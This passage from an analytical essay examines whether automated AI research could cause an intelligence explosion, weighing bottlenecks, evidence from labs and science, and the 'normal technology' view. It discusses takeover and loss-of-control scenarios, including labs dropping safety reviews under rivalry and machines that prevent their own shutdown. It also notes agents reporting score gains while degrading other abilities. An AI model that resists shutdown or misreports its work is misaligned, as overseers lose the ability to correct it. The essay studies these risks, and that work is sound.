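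His data mostly describe an economy before AI could do research, so they are poor evidence about the 2030s. The tests are still useful because they need no measure of machine intelligence and can provide evidence against an explosion as well as for it. But they would be late to detect an explosion that began inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it to produce other things that people will pay for. Narrow abilities could accelerate for some time while broad ones hardly changed, and national statistics would show little until hospitals, builders and factories had found a use for the results.

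## What could keep the loop from running away

In the simplest form of the growth equation, research effort rises in step with AI software. But an AI company also needs human judgement, chips, data and time, and better software does not automatically supply more of them. A shortage of any one could hold back progress even if the returns to research, r, are well above 1.

### The last tenth of the work

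Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI then makes 90 days of the work instantaneous. The rest of the work still takes 10 days, so the project finishes ten times as fast. A better AI would not shorten the project further, because its part already takes no time. In general, if a share h of the work keeps its old speed, the whole project can go at most 1/h times as fast.

New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains that in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating invention leads to runaway growth only if machines do all of it. If people keep a sufficiently important part, growth stays steady. But the steady rate could still be very high, since a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into a year.

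By the same arithmetic, a laboratory has more reason to remove people from the process as it automates more of the work. When people do all 100 days of work, automating one day saves 1% of the time. When 10 days remain, it saves 10%, and when two remain, it saves half. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some jobs that people still do in building a model, such as finding new sources of training data and checking that the finished model won't cause harm. A two-day safety review takes 2% of the original project but 20% of one cut to 10 days. The laboratory therefore has the most to gain from dropping human checks when few of them are left, and it may fear that a rival will drop them first.

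The human share may also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that each 1% rise in the level of technology cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. People then remain necessary at every stage, but the limit of 1/h keeps rising. If h falls from 10% to 5%, for example, the limit rises from ten times to twenty. Progress could keep accelerating without full automation if h fell fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

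A similar limit applies to the software that AI is improving. Suppose a training process uses 100 units of computing power, split equally between two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step 100 times as efficient, the process still needs 50.5 units, so it is slightly less than twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI makes rapid progress on the parts it is good at and then stalls until it can improve the others.

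### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, they could plan each experiment more carefully, but they could not run a hundred times as many.

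Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A common formula, the constant-elasticity production function, combines computing power for experiments, K, with the thinking done by people and AI, L, into research effort, F:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Research effort is a kind of average of the two inputs, and the weight γ (gamma) measures how much computing power matters. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input dominates the average. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

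For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and K stays at 1. The formula becomes F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L) with poor substitution (σ = 0.5) and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √L)² with easy substitution (σ = 2).

| Thinking (L) | Research effort at σ = 0.5 | Research effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

When thinking substitutes poorly for experiments, even ten thousand times as much thinking less than doubles research effort. If γ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the limit is a tenfold increase, the same as in the 100-day project, and experiments correspond to the slow tenth of the work.

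Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion in software alone would require. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is one half. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

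They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, looking at how much more computing power the companies used per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. One version of the model, which counts raw computing power, gave a σ of 2.58, meaning very easy substitution. The other version, which counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

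An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. The company seems to have replaced people with chips very readily, and σ is 2. But suppose its largest model also needs 100 times as much computing power to train. A full-size experiment is then ten times more expensive relative to wages, yet the company runs as many per researcher as before. It has not replaced experiments with researchers' thinking, even though experiments became relatively more expensive, so σ is zero.

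Counting experiments makes sense if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. However, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing at every company. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the experiment-based estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that implies nine times as much computing for research as for final training. The raw-computing estimate has better data behind it but doesn't account for the growing size of the models, so neither estimate is a sound basis for a forecast.

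Researchers can also loosen the limit by learning more from small experiments. If they can predict how a full-size model will behave from tests that use a thousandth of the computing power, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu held this ability fixed, but AI researchers might improve it.

### Data, time, chips and power

Training data could run short too. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and some guesses are that they use around 20% of their computing power to generate data. AI can produce its own training data in mathematics and programming, where companies can check its answers and discard those that fail. Data for other skills depends on experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments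 for AI developers, told Transformer that a limited number of people are skilled at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and that rushing the work would "just produce slop".

Tom Davidson thinks AI researchers would find a way to learn from far less data, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager also draws on about sixteen years of experience of the physical world, but people still learn from much less data than current AI does. Better learning is therefore possible, but we can't infer from this how long AI researchers would take to discover it. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, expects automated researchers to be weakest at this kind of conceptual advance. He also thinks that much of what a good researcher knows is not written down.

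Experiments also take time, however fast the researchers think. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip round the loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each trip takes exactly three months, as a single large training run can, and improves software twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold, with the factor doubling each time. Software is about 1,000 times as good after a year and about 69 billion times as good after two. This is faster than the exponential growth that a fixed factor would produce, but it never becomes infinite. A minimum time per trip therefore rules out a literal singularity in the formula, but could still allow progress far too fast for people to follow.

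Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. New data centres need land, electricity and the consent of their neighbours, and local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Money is also a limit. An industry that spent 1% of the world's output and tripled its spending every year would need 81% after four years.

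A loop that runs on software alone assumes a fixed stock of chips, so a slower supply of chips would not by itself stop it. The slower supply would matter a lot if other research inputs are poor substitutes for chips, because research could then grow only about as fast as the stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until a company had more computing power for training.

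AI agents that do research run on the same chips needed for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and even after the increase, most of the chips may have been doing other work. The share cannot keep growing at that rate, and further large increases would leave fewer chips for testing the agents' ideas.

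### Work that no program can mark

AI learns fastest where a program can check its answers, and much of research offers no such check. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. If a project needs 20 such steps in a row and nobody corrects failures, the chance that every step succeeds is about 5% (0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times). A reliable automatic check at each step would greatly raise that chance, because the AI could retry the steps it failed.

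Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. It says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent can easily report that it raised a programming score, but it may take weeks to notice that the same change made the model worse at judging an argument.

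The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes at length. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that in both fields AI can check its results and practise thousands of times. This is less true of deciding whether a new model has good judgement, or which project should get a year's computing power, than of making a training program run faster. AI may therefore speed up the checkable work first and leave the rest as the slow tenth.

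### Naam's estimate of the loop

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress and eventually autonomous self-improvement, but no sudden explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. His October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, repeats the estimate and cites figures from OpenAI. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

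These figures allow a simple reconstruction of the estimate, though Naam's own derivation may differ:

1. An increase of 124 times is about seven doublings, and an increase of 1.6 times is about two-thirds of a doubling. Each doubling of AI activity therefore went with about a tenth of a doubling in experiments.
2. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. If experiments measure research effort, effort then rises by a tenth of a doubling.
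3. Multiplying by r gives the improvement in software that follows. It is 0.1 of a doubling if r is 1, and 0.2 if r is 2.
4. To sustain itself, the loop has to turn one doubling of software into at least one more. It is therefore too weak by a factor of 10 if r is 1, or 5 if r is 2.

The calculation assumes that the average over the whole period describes the loop's present strength, which can be badly wrong if AI did almost nothing at the start. Suppose AI first contributed 0.5% as much as a human researcher, and its contribution then grew in proportion to tokens. Output per researcher would rise from 1.005 to 1.62, matching the observed 1.6-fold increase with no diminishing returns to AI work. The next doubling of tokens would raise output to 2.24, or by almost half a doubling. With r between 1 and 2, the loop would already have between about half and nearly all of the strength it needs.

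OpenAI (2026) reports that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August used more than $600 worth of AI work a day at public prices. This makes the low-base explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since much of the extra text could be repetition or dead ends.

The reconstruction also assumes that the number of experiments measures research progress, but a researcher who uses AI to choose better experiments may learn more from the same number. The supply of chips may also have limited the number of experiments, in which case the figure points more to a computing bottleneck than to useless agents. But models improved over the same period, so some of the rise in experiments may have come from better AI rather than more of it. The gain from quantity alone would then be even smaller than a tenth.

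Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is 15% per index point. Compared with a gain of about 9%, that implies a smaller gap, with the loop about 1.7 times too weak. The 9% figure relies on Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues thought was very likely too high. If Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 times is right, the same method gives under 3% per point, and the loop is again about five times too weak. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI has already helped researchers.

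After Naam's first article, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This weakens one of his arguments, which, in Noahpinion's summary, was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. On Redwood's model, the finding also fits a fourfold gain for researchers better than a gain of 1.55 times, which favours the smaller gap. However, the fourfold gain came from more capable models than those in the earlier calculation, so the improvement per point could still be below 9%.

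Sceptics dispute what the doubling means. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power appears to have grown even faster than its capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. That answers part of the objection, but companies also buy chips for experiments and running agents. Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, mentions other explanations, including a one-time jump and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning.

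In his October article, Naam asks whether using more agents could make up for a weak loop. He contrasts the limited experimental evidence with the assumptions in models of an explosion. If output grows as the 0.5 power of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents, and at a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6-fold, which is hard to reconcile with the usual finding that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

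The experiments may underestimate newer systems, though. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. In September 2026, about 10,000 of its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after working for 88 hours. This is strong evidence that large groups of agents can do difficult work, but it doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents added, which Naam's argument depends on.

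### Hardware and factories that improve themselves

Most of these limits assume a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve itself: better software, better chip technology, and more chip production. They lead to three possible explosions:

- In a software explosion, better software is enough on its own.
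- In an AI-technology explosion, AI improves both software and the design of chips, while chip production need not improve.
- In a full-stack explosion, AI also has to expand and improve chip production.

Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, because its main delay is training a new model. It expects the production loop to come last, because new factories have to be built.

Better chips help because they increase both inputs to research, computing power for experiments and AI thinking. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, even if one is a poor substitute for the other. The benefit is smaller if a company uses the new chips to train ever larger models, because each full-size experiment then needs more computing power and the company may be able to run no more of them than before.

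Loops that are too weak alone can also be strong enough together. When Cunningham and colleagues include the loop that runs through revenue, the strengths of the loops add up. As an invented example, suppose each 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.7% through software, 0.2% through better chip designs and 0.2% through more factories. Progress then accelerates because the total is 1.1%, although no single loop could sustain it.

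Automated factories could also speed up the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes three feedback loops through which AI able to do a worker's job could transform the world. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise economic growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. If robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves every two years, for example, output could double every two years until land, energy or raw materials ran short. They would also build chips and power stations, which would gradually ease the limits on AI research.

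The knowledge needed to run a chip factory is a serious obstacle to a runaway loop. Reed imagined every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thought developers would need months of these recordings before they could begin, and that their first attempt would fail. Davidson would reply that an AI that learns as quickly as people do could pick up the work the way a new employee does. Even then, the factories would need sites, machinery and electricity, and local opponents can block a factory or a power line as they have blocked data centres.

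## Whether growing reliance must end in a singularity

Limits on chips, data and judgement affect only one part of the path from everyday reliance to a singularity. Written out as an argument, the whole path looks like this:

1. People come to rely on machines wherever machines do better than people.
2. Their reliance extends to AI research.
3. Automated research makes AI progress faster and faster.
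4. People cannot follow progress at that speed.
5. So the direction of events passes to machines, and people cannot get it back.

Each statement sounds like a natural consequence of the one before it, but none of them follows without further evidence.

### Testing the argument

Some of the best evidence that people adopt a machine where it does better comes from a randomised experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took about 31,000 papers that scientists had posted online in the first half of 2024 and emailed AI-written comments on half of them to their authors. Over the next month, these authors posted about five more revisions per thousand papers than the others, a rise of 12.55%. A year later, among authors who had previously shown little sign of using AI, AI had written an estimated 15.0% of the text in the abstracts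 of those who got the email, compared with 14.2% for the rest.

The effects are small, but they came from a single unsolicited email. They appeared mainly among scientists outside English-speaking countries and those early in their careers, who often have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. These scientists seem to have used the machine where it was better than the help they already had.

The opening claim is not universally true, though, because laws and professions can keep better machines out of use. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

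Even where the rule holds, it covers AI research only if machines are better at that work. Evidence for this has to come from the laboratories. It is strong for tasks with a clear test of success, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research by August 2026. For open-ended research the evidence is weak, and Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers leading AI agents wrote about their attempts at it.

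Whether automated research keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research and on bottlenecks. How much the rest of society relies on AI is almost no evidence about either. Every office in a country could run on AI, and progress would still fade if the returns to AI software research (r) were 0.8. METR's measurements at Anthropic are not yet enough to tell whether the acceleration there will continue.

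In one sense, people almost certainly cannot follow fast progress, because if machines did a year's research in a week, nobody could read all of it. But people may still be able to judge the results, as with Kaczynski's machines, or to stop the work, as the Chicago exchange's rule stopped trading, and either would be enough to keep control.

Speed does not make the loss permanent either. Even if a laboratory's research has gone far beyond what its staff understand, they could still switch off the computers, unless stopping would do too much damage, the machines prevent it or the staff fear that a rival will carry on. Reliance therefore provides the money and rivalry that lead companies to automate their research, and later makes stopping the machines too damaging. But the public may rely on different machines from the laboratory. If hospitals depend on an older model, the company could shut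 down its research agents without disrupting the hospitals.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its steps, because each step needs its own support. If each of the five statements had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, an illustrative figure, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. The probability that people lose control is a separate question, because gradual disempowerment could cause that without an acceleration in AI research. Refuting one step therefore rules out only this route.

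### Reliance and explosion in four combinations

An intelligence explosion could happen with or without heavy reliance on AI across society:

| | No intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Little reliance on AI | AI is one useful tool among many | One laboratory automates its research and gets far ahead |
| Heavy reliance on AI | Society depends on machines that improve slowly or not at all | Dependence and runaway progress occur together |

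E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* imagines heavy reliance without an intelligence explosion. People live alone in underground rooms, and the Machine provides their air, food, music and conversation. Nobody is building a better Machine. Those who understood the whole Machine have died, and each of their successors has mastered only part of the instructions they left. People give up the respirators they need to visit the surface, and soon begin praying to the Machine.

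The breakdown begins with small faults. Vashti, a lecturer, complains about sighing noises in her music. A committee promises a repair that never comes, and eventually she hears the sighs as part of the melody. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water in the same way. They become angry again when their beds fail to appear, but the committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. Then the communication system fails all over the world without warning. The light and air fail next, and the people underground die. Before Vashti dies, her son Kuno, who has been outside, tells her that other people are still alive on the surface.

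In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people lose control of a machine that has no aims of its own and never becomes more intelligent. They can no longer repair it, and they lower their standards instead of insisting on repairs. Complaints fall as the Machine gets worse, so an official who judged it by their number would have thought for years that it was improving. The Machine also has no competitors, whereas a company whose AI got steadily worse would lose customers to a rival. This kind of decline is therefore most likely where one system has a monopoly or all the available systems share the same fault.

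An intelligence explosion in a single laboratory would create a different danger, because it might happen when most hospitals, courts and factories had barely started using AI. People could easily do without the new system because they had never had it, but the system, or the company that controlled it, might still be able to impose its will on them. Keeping loan officers in practice would protect a bank against dependence but not against this danger.

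### How reliance could slow progress

Reliance could also prevent an intelligence explosion if dependence on AI damaged the research that improves AI. Most of the evidence on this comes from other sciences.

One possible cause is lost expertise. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists (those who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of senior scientists was only about 11% lower. If AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn, a field may later lack people who can supervise it, as Bainbridge feared in automated factories. However, junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who did not, so AI may have helped some of them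 learn faster.

Researchers may also understand less of each other's work. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) studied 117,211 PLOS ONE papers that list what each author did. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, fewer people took part in each task than expected from earlier trends, and each researcher did a narrower range of tasks. These researchers somewhat resemble Forster's workers, who know their own duties better and their neighbours' less. With less overlap, fewer colleagues can notice a mistake. The main evidence that AI caused the change is the timing of the change.

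A related concern is that science depends partly on research taking effort. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) examines whether AI speeds up research before or after anyone knows that a line of inquiry is worthwhile. A researcher who has to spend a year on an experiment has good reason to first consider whether it is worth doing. If AI makes it easy to turn a weak idea into a finished paper, other people have to spend time discovering that the idea was weak.

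Reliance could also make ideas more uniform. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In batches of papers that used AI, the distance from the centre to the farthest paper was typically 4.63% shorter than in batches that did not. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on each other's work. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, so, like the two banks, each had a good reason to continue even if the group did worse.

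The paper's title overstates this result. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and only 0.75% of the papers in their collection used AI, so even a clear narrowing among the AI papers could hardly have changed science as a whole. Most of the AI was older machine learning, which needs large datasets and so draws researchers towards subjects that have them.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked whole disciplines using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Most trends continued after language models arrived. The range of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It appeared to shrink in biomedicine, but largely because more papers contained the same standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. Topics in computer science did converge, but they had been converging almost steadily since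 2015 as researchers concentrated on deep learning.

Computer science is the most relevant discipline because it includes AI research. Its topics converged during a decade of very rapid progress in AI, so a field can become narrower and faster at the same time. The harm may come later, if the favoured approach stops producing results and few people have worked on alternatives. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes a simulation with this pattern, in which shared AI advice brought large early gains but the simulated researchers then settled on a solution too soon. Groups of narrow specialists still ended up slightly better off than without the advice, because it filled gaps in what they could explore, while groups with broader expertise often ended up worse off.

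Newer AI may produce less uniform ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own recent papers. Models that don't reason before answering tended to propose similar hypotheses, while reasoning models proposed a wider range. But all 26 models were less likely than people to propose a null hypothesis, in which one thing has no effect on another. After ChatGPT's release, the share of papers without any null claims also rose in medicine and social science. If scientists stop reporting what does not work, others will waste time trying it again.

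There is also evidence that AI makes individual papers more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined more than a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. One of its measures counts citations over ten years, so it can be complete only for papers from about 2015 or earlier and reveals little about language models. The result is compatible with a narrower field, because many researchers can combine ideas in unusual ways within the same popular area.

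More adventurous research can also slow growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between existing pieces of knowledge. A moderately capable AI encourages researchers to work close to what they already know, which can raise growth when ideas are getting harder to find. A highly capable AI encourages them to explore farther away. Knowledge is then spread more thinly, which can slow growth even though AI makes each researcher more productive.

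Shared errors could make research fragile. In a simulation by Bao and colleagues, each study's result combines the true effect with an error of its own and an error shared with other studies that used AI. Averaging many studies cancels out the separate errors but leaves the shared one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single study is typically wrong by 10 points, so the average of 100 independent studies is typically wrong by 1 point. If AI makes it possible to run 1,000 studies, but a tenth of the variance in their errors is shared, the average is typically wrong by about 3.2 points (the square root of 100 × (0.1 + 0.9/1,000)). The average is less accurate despite including ten times as many studies, and researchers who assume that the errors are independent will believe it is accurate to within about 0.3 points.

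AI research has some protection against shared errors because researchers can test some results directly, for example by measuring whether a training program runs faster. Shared errors would do more damage where no such test exists, as in judging whether a new model is safe. At Anthropic, reliance on AI and the speed of progress rose together in 2026, so the gains have so far been larger than any losses. Lost expertise could still cause trouble later, when the company needs people to solve a problem its AI cannot.

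### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether rapid progress in laboratories would transform society equally fast. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to have transformative effects over decades. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

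They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with language models (an invention), code editors that use them (a product) and individuals using such editors to create simple apps (early adoption). A company can release a better model in a day, but its customers may need years to reorganise their work around it. Bianchini and Coroama recall that factories at first used electricity within their existing layouts, and got the full gain in productivity only after their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work.

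In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend this to AI that improves itself. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on its power "are (and should be) external" to the system. For example, an AI that excels at chemistry would still need permission to test a drug on patients.

In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan give more weight to rapid progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure it. But they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

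Medicine shows how Kapoor and colleagues differ from both. If discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, instant discovery would shorten the process by only a third. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison of faster discovery to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Kapoor and colleagues go beyond identifying the cause of the delay to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and how regulators might need to change.

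Their view gets some support from a study of research teams. Bianchini and Coroama found that the changes after ChatGPT's release were concentrated in newly formed teams, while teams whose members had all worked together before changed much less. Habit seems to slow the effects of a new technology. But the same result suggests that new organisations could avoid this delay, since they can adopt AI without waiting for old ones to change. This study and Bekkerman and colleagues' study of whole disciplines also cover papers only up to 2025, before AI led much of the research even at Anthropic.

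### Why gradual effects may not last

The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. The mathematics of hyperbolic growth supports this objection, because the early doublings are slow enough to look ordinary. A slow start is therefore poor evidence against explosive growth later, though it isn't evidence for it either, since most technologies that start slowly never grow explosively.

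Another reply is that AI could replace the people whose habits cause the delay. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks, as Kulveit and colleagues do, what would be left for people if machines took over mental work too. An existing company has to retrain its staff and persuade its managers before it can reorganise. A new company staffed mostly by AI would have far fewer people to retrain, which would remove a large source of delay, though it might still need customers, permits and buildings.

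Slow adoption also offers less protection against misuse, because one attacker can do serious harm with a system that most companies have not yet learned to use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, supporters of the normal-technology view acknowledge that many readers accept their economic argument but not their views on safety. They reply that their argument about misuse depends on building resilience throughout society rather than on slow adoption, which is the basis of their argument about jobs.

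More important for the argument about a singularity, AI research does not have to wait for the rest of society to adopt AI. A laboratory can use a new model internally before selling it, and the work it most wants to speed up is its own. Slow change elsewhere is therefore weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion could start in a laboratory, but much better evidence about how soon the effects would reach hospitals and factories.

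Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a system confined by outside limits would still be under control, however fast it improved. This is a good answer if people keep the limits in place. But when they write that the limits "should be" external, they are also making a recommendation, which governments and companies may not follow. A drug regulator can delay an AI-designed medicine as long as the regulator has the state's support. If a rival country approves such medicines in a month, voters may demand the same speed from their own regulator, which might manage it only by letting AI assess the applications. Outside limits slow AI down most reliably when the people who enforce them neither depend on AI nor fear falling behind.

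### If people merge with their machines

The argument so far assumes that people and machines are separate, so that people lose whatever control machines gain. Kurzweil rejected this assumption. He expected tiny devices in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers, until their biological and artificial thinking formed a single mind. Relying on the artificial part would then mean giving up no more control than relying on one's own memory. He could therefore accept that progress will become too fast for unaided people and still deny that humanity will lose control of it, because people would no longer be unaided.

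The main objection is that joining two systems does not settle which one makes the decisions. Kurzweil thought that the biological part of the mind has a roughly fixed capacity, and that the artificial part would at least double in power every year. If the two start out equal, the artificial part has more than 99.9% of the total capacity after ten years. If the biological part must approve every decision, it slows the artificial part down, and people who skip the approval will outpace those who insist on it. If the biological part does not approve the decisions, the person's brain has delegated them to a machine, even though the machine is inside the person.

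Kurzweil answers that someone who changes gradually remains the same person. An adult's abilities far exceed those of the child she was, yet nobody thinks the child lost control to the adult. The comparison works best if the artificial part develops from the person's own experiences and wishes, as an adult's mind develops from a child's. It is much weaker if a company controls that part. Otto's notebook was safe from such interference, and he would have needed that protection even more if the notebook had made his decisions.

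The merger would also have to come before an intelligence explosion. Brain implants so far mostly help people with illnesses or paralysis, while AI already does much of the research at the companies that build it. If the explosion came first, people would probably depend on the machines to design the connection between brains and AI. Good's condition would then apply to Kurzweil's future too, since the machines would have to be docile enough to design a connection that left people in control.

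## When a singularity has been predicted, and how the predictions have fared

Whether people will merge with their machines in time, as Kurzweil hopes, depends on how soon an intelligence explosion comes, if it comes at all. Forecasters have predicted dates since the 1960s, but for different events.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2000 | Failed |
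| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Von Foerster's date has also passed, but his formula was about population, not machines.

Good's prediction missed by a wide margin. The best computers of 2000 could beat people at chess but could not hold a sensible conversation. Good had claimed only better-than-even odds, however, and such forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

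Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He made a bolder prediction in the abstract of the same essay, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023. This version of the forecast is too vague to score, because a defender could say that the means already existed then and that companies only had to scale them up.

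Whether Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 comes true also depends on what counts as human level. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a machine would pass a strict Turing test, in which judges question it at length and cannot tell it from a person. Without an agreed test, both sides could claim victory, because AI's abilities are so uneven. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* quotes Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who said in October 2026 that AI was already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but could still lack common sense. He thought general superintelligence might be a year to 18 months away.

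Kurzweil expected the artificial intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He did not mean 2045 as the date when a machine would first improve itself. If an intelligence explosion happened in 2027, his date would probably be much too late.

### What surveys found

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance by 2027. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

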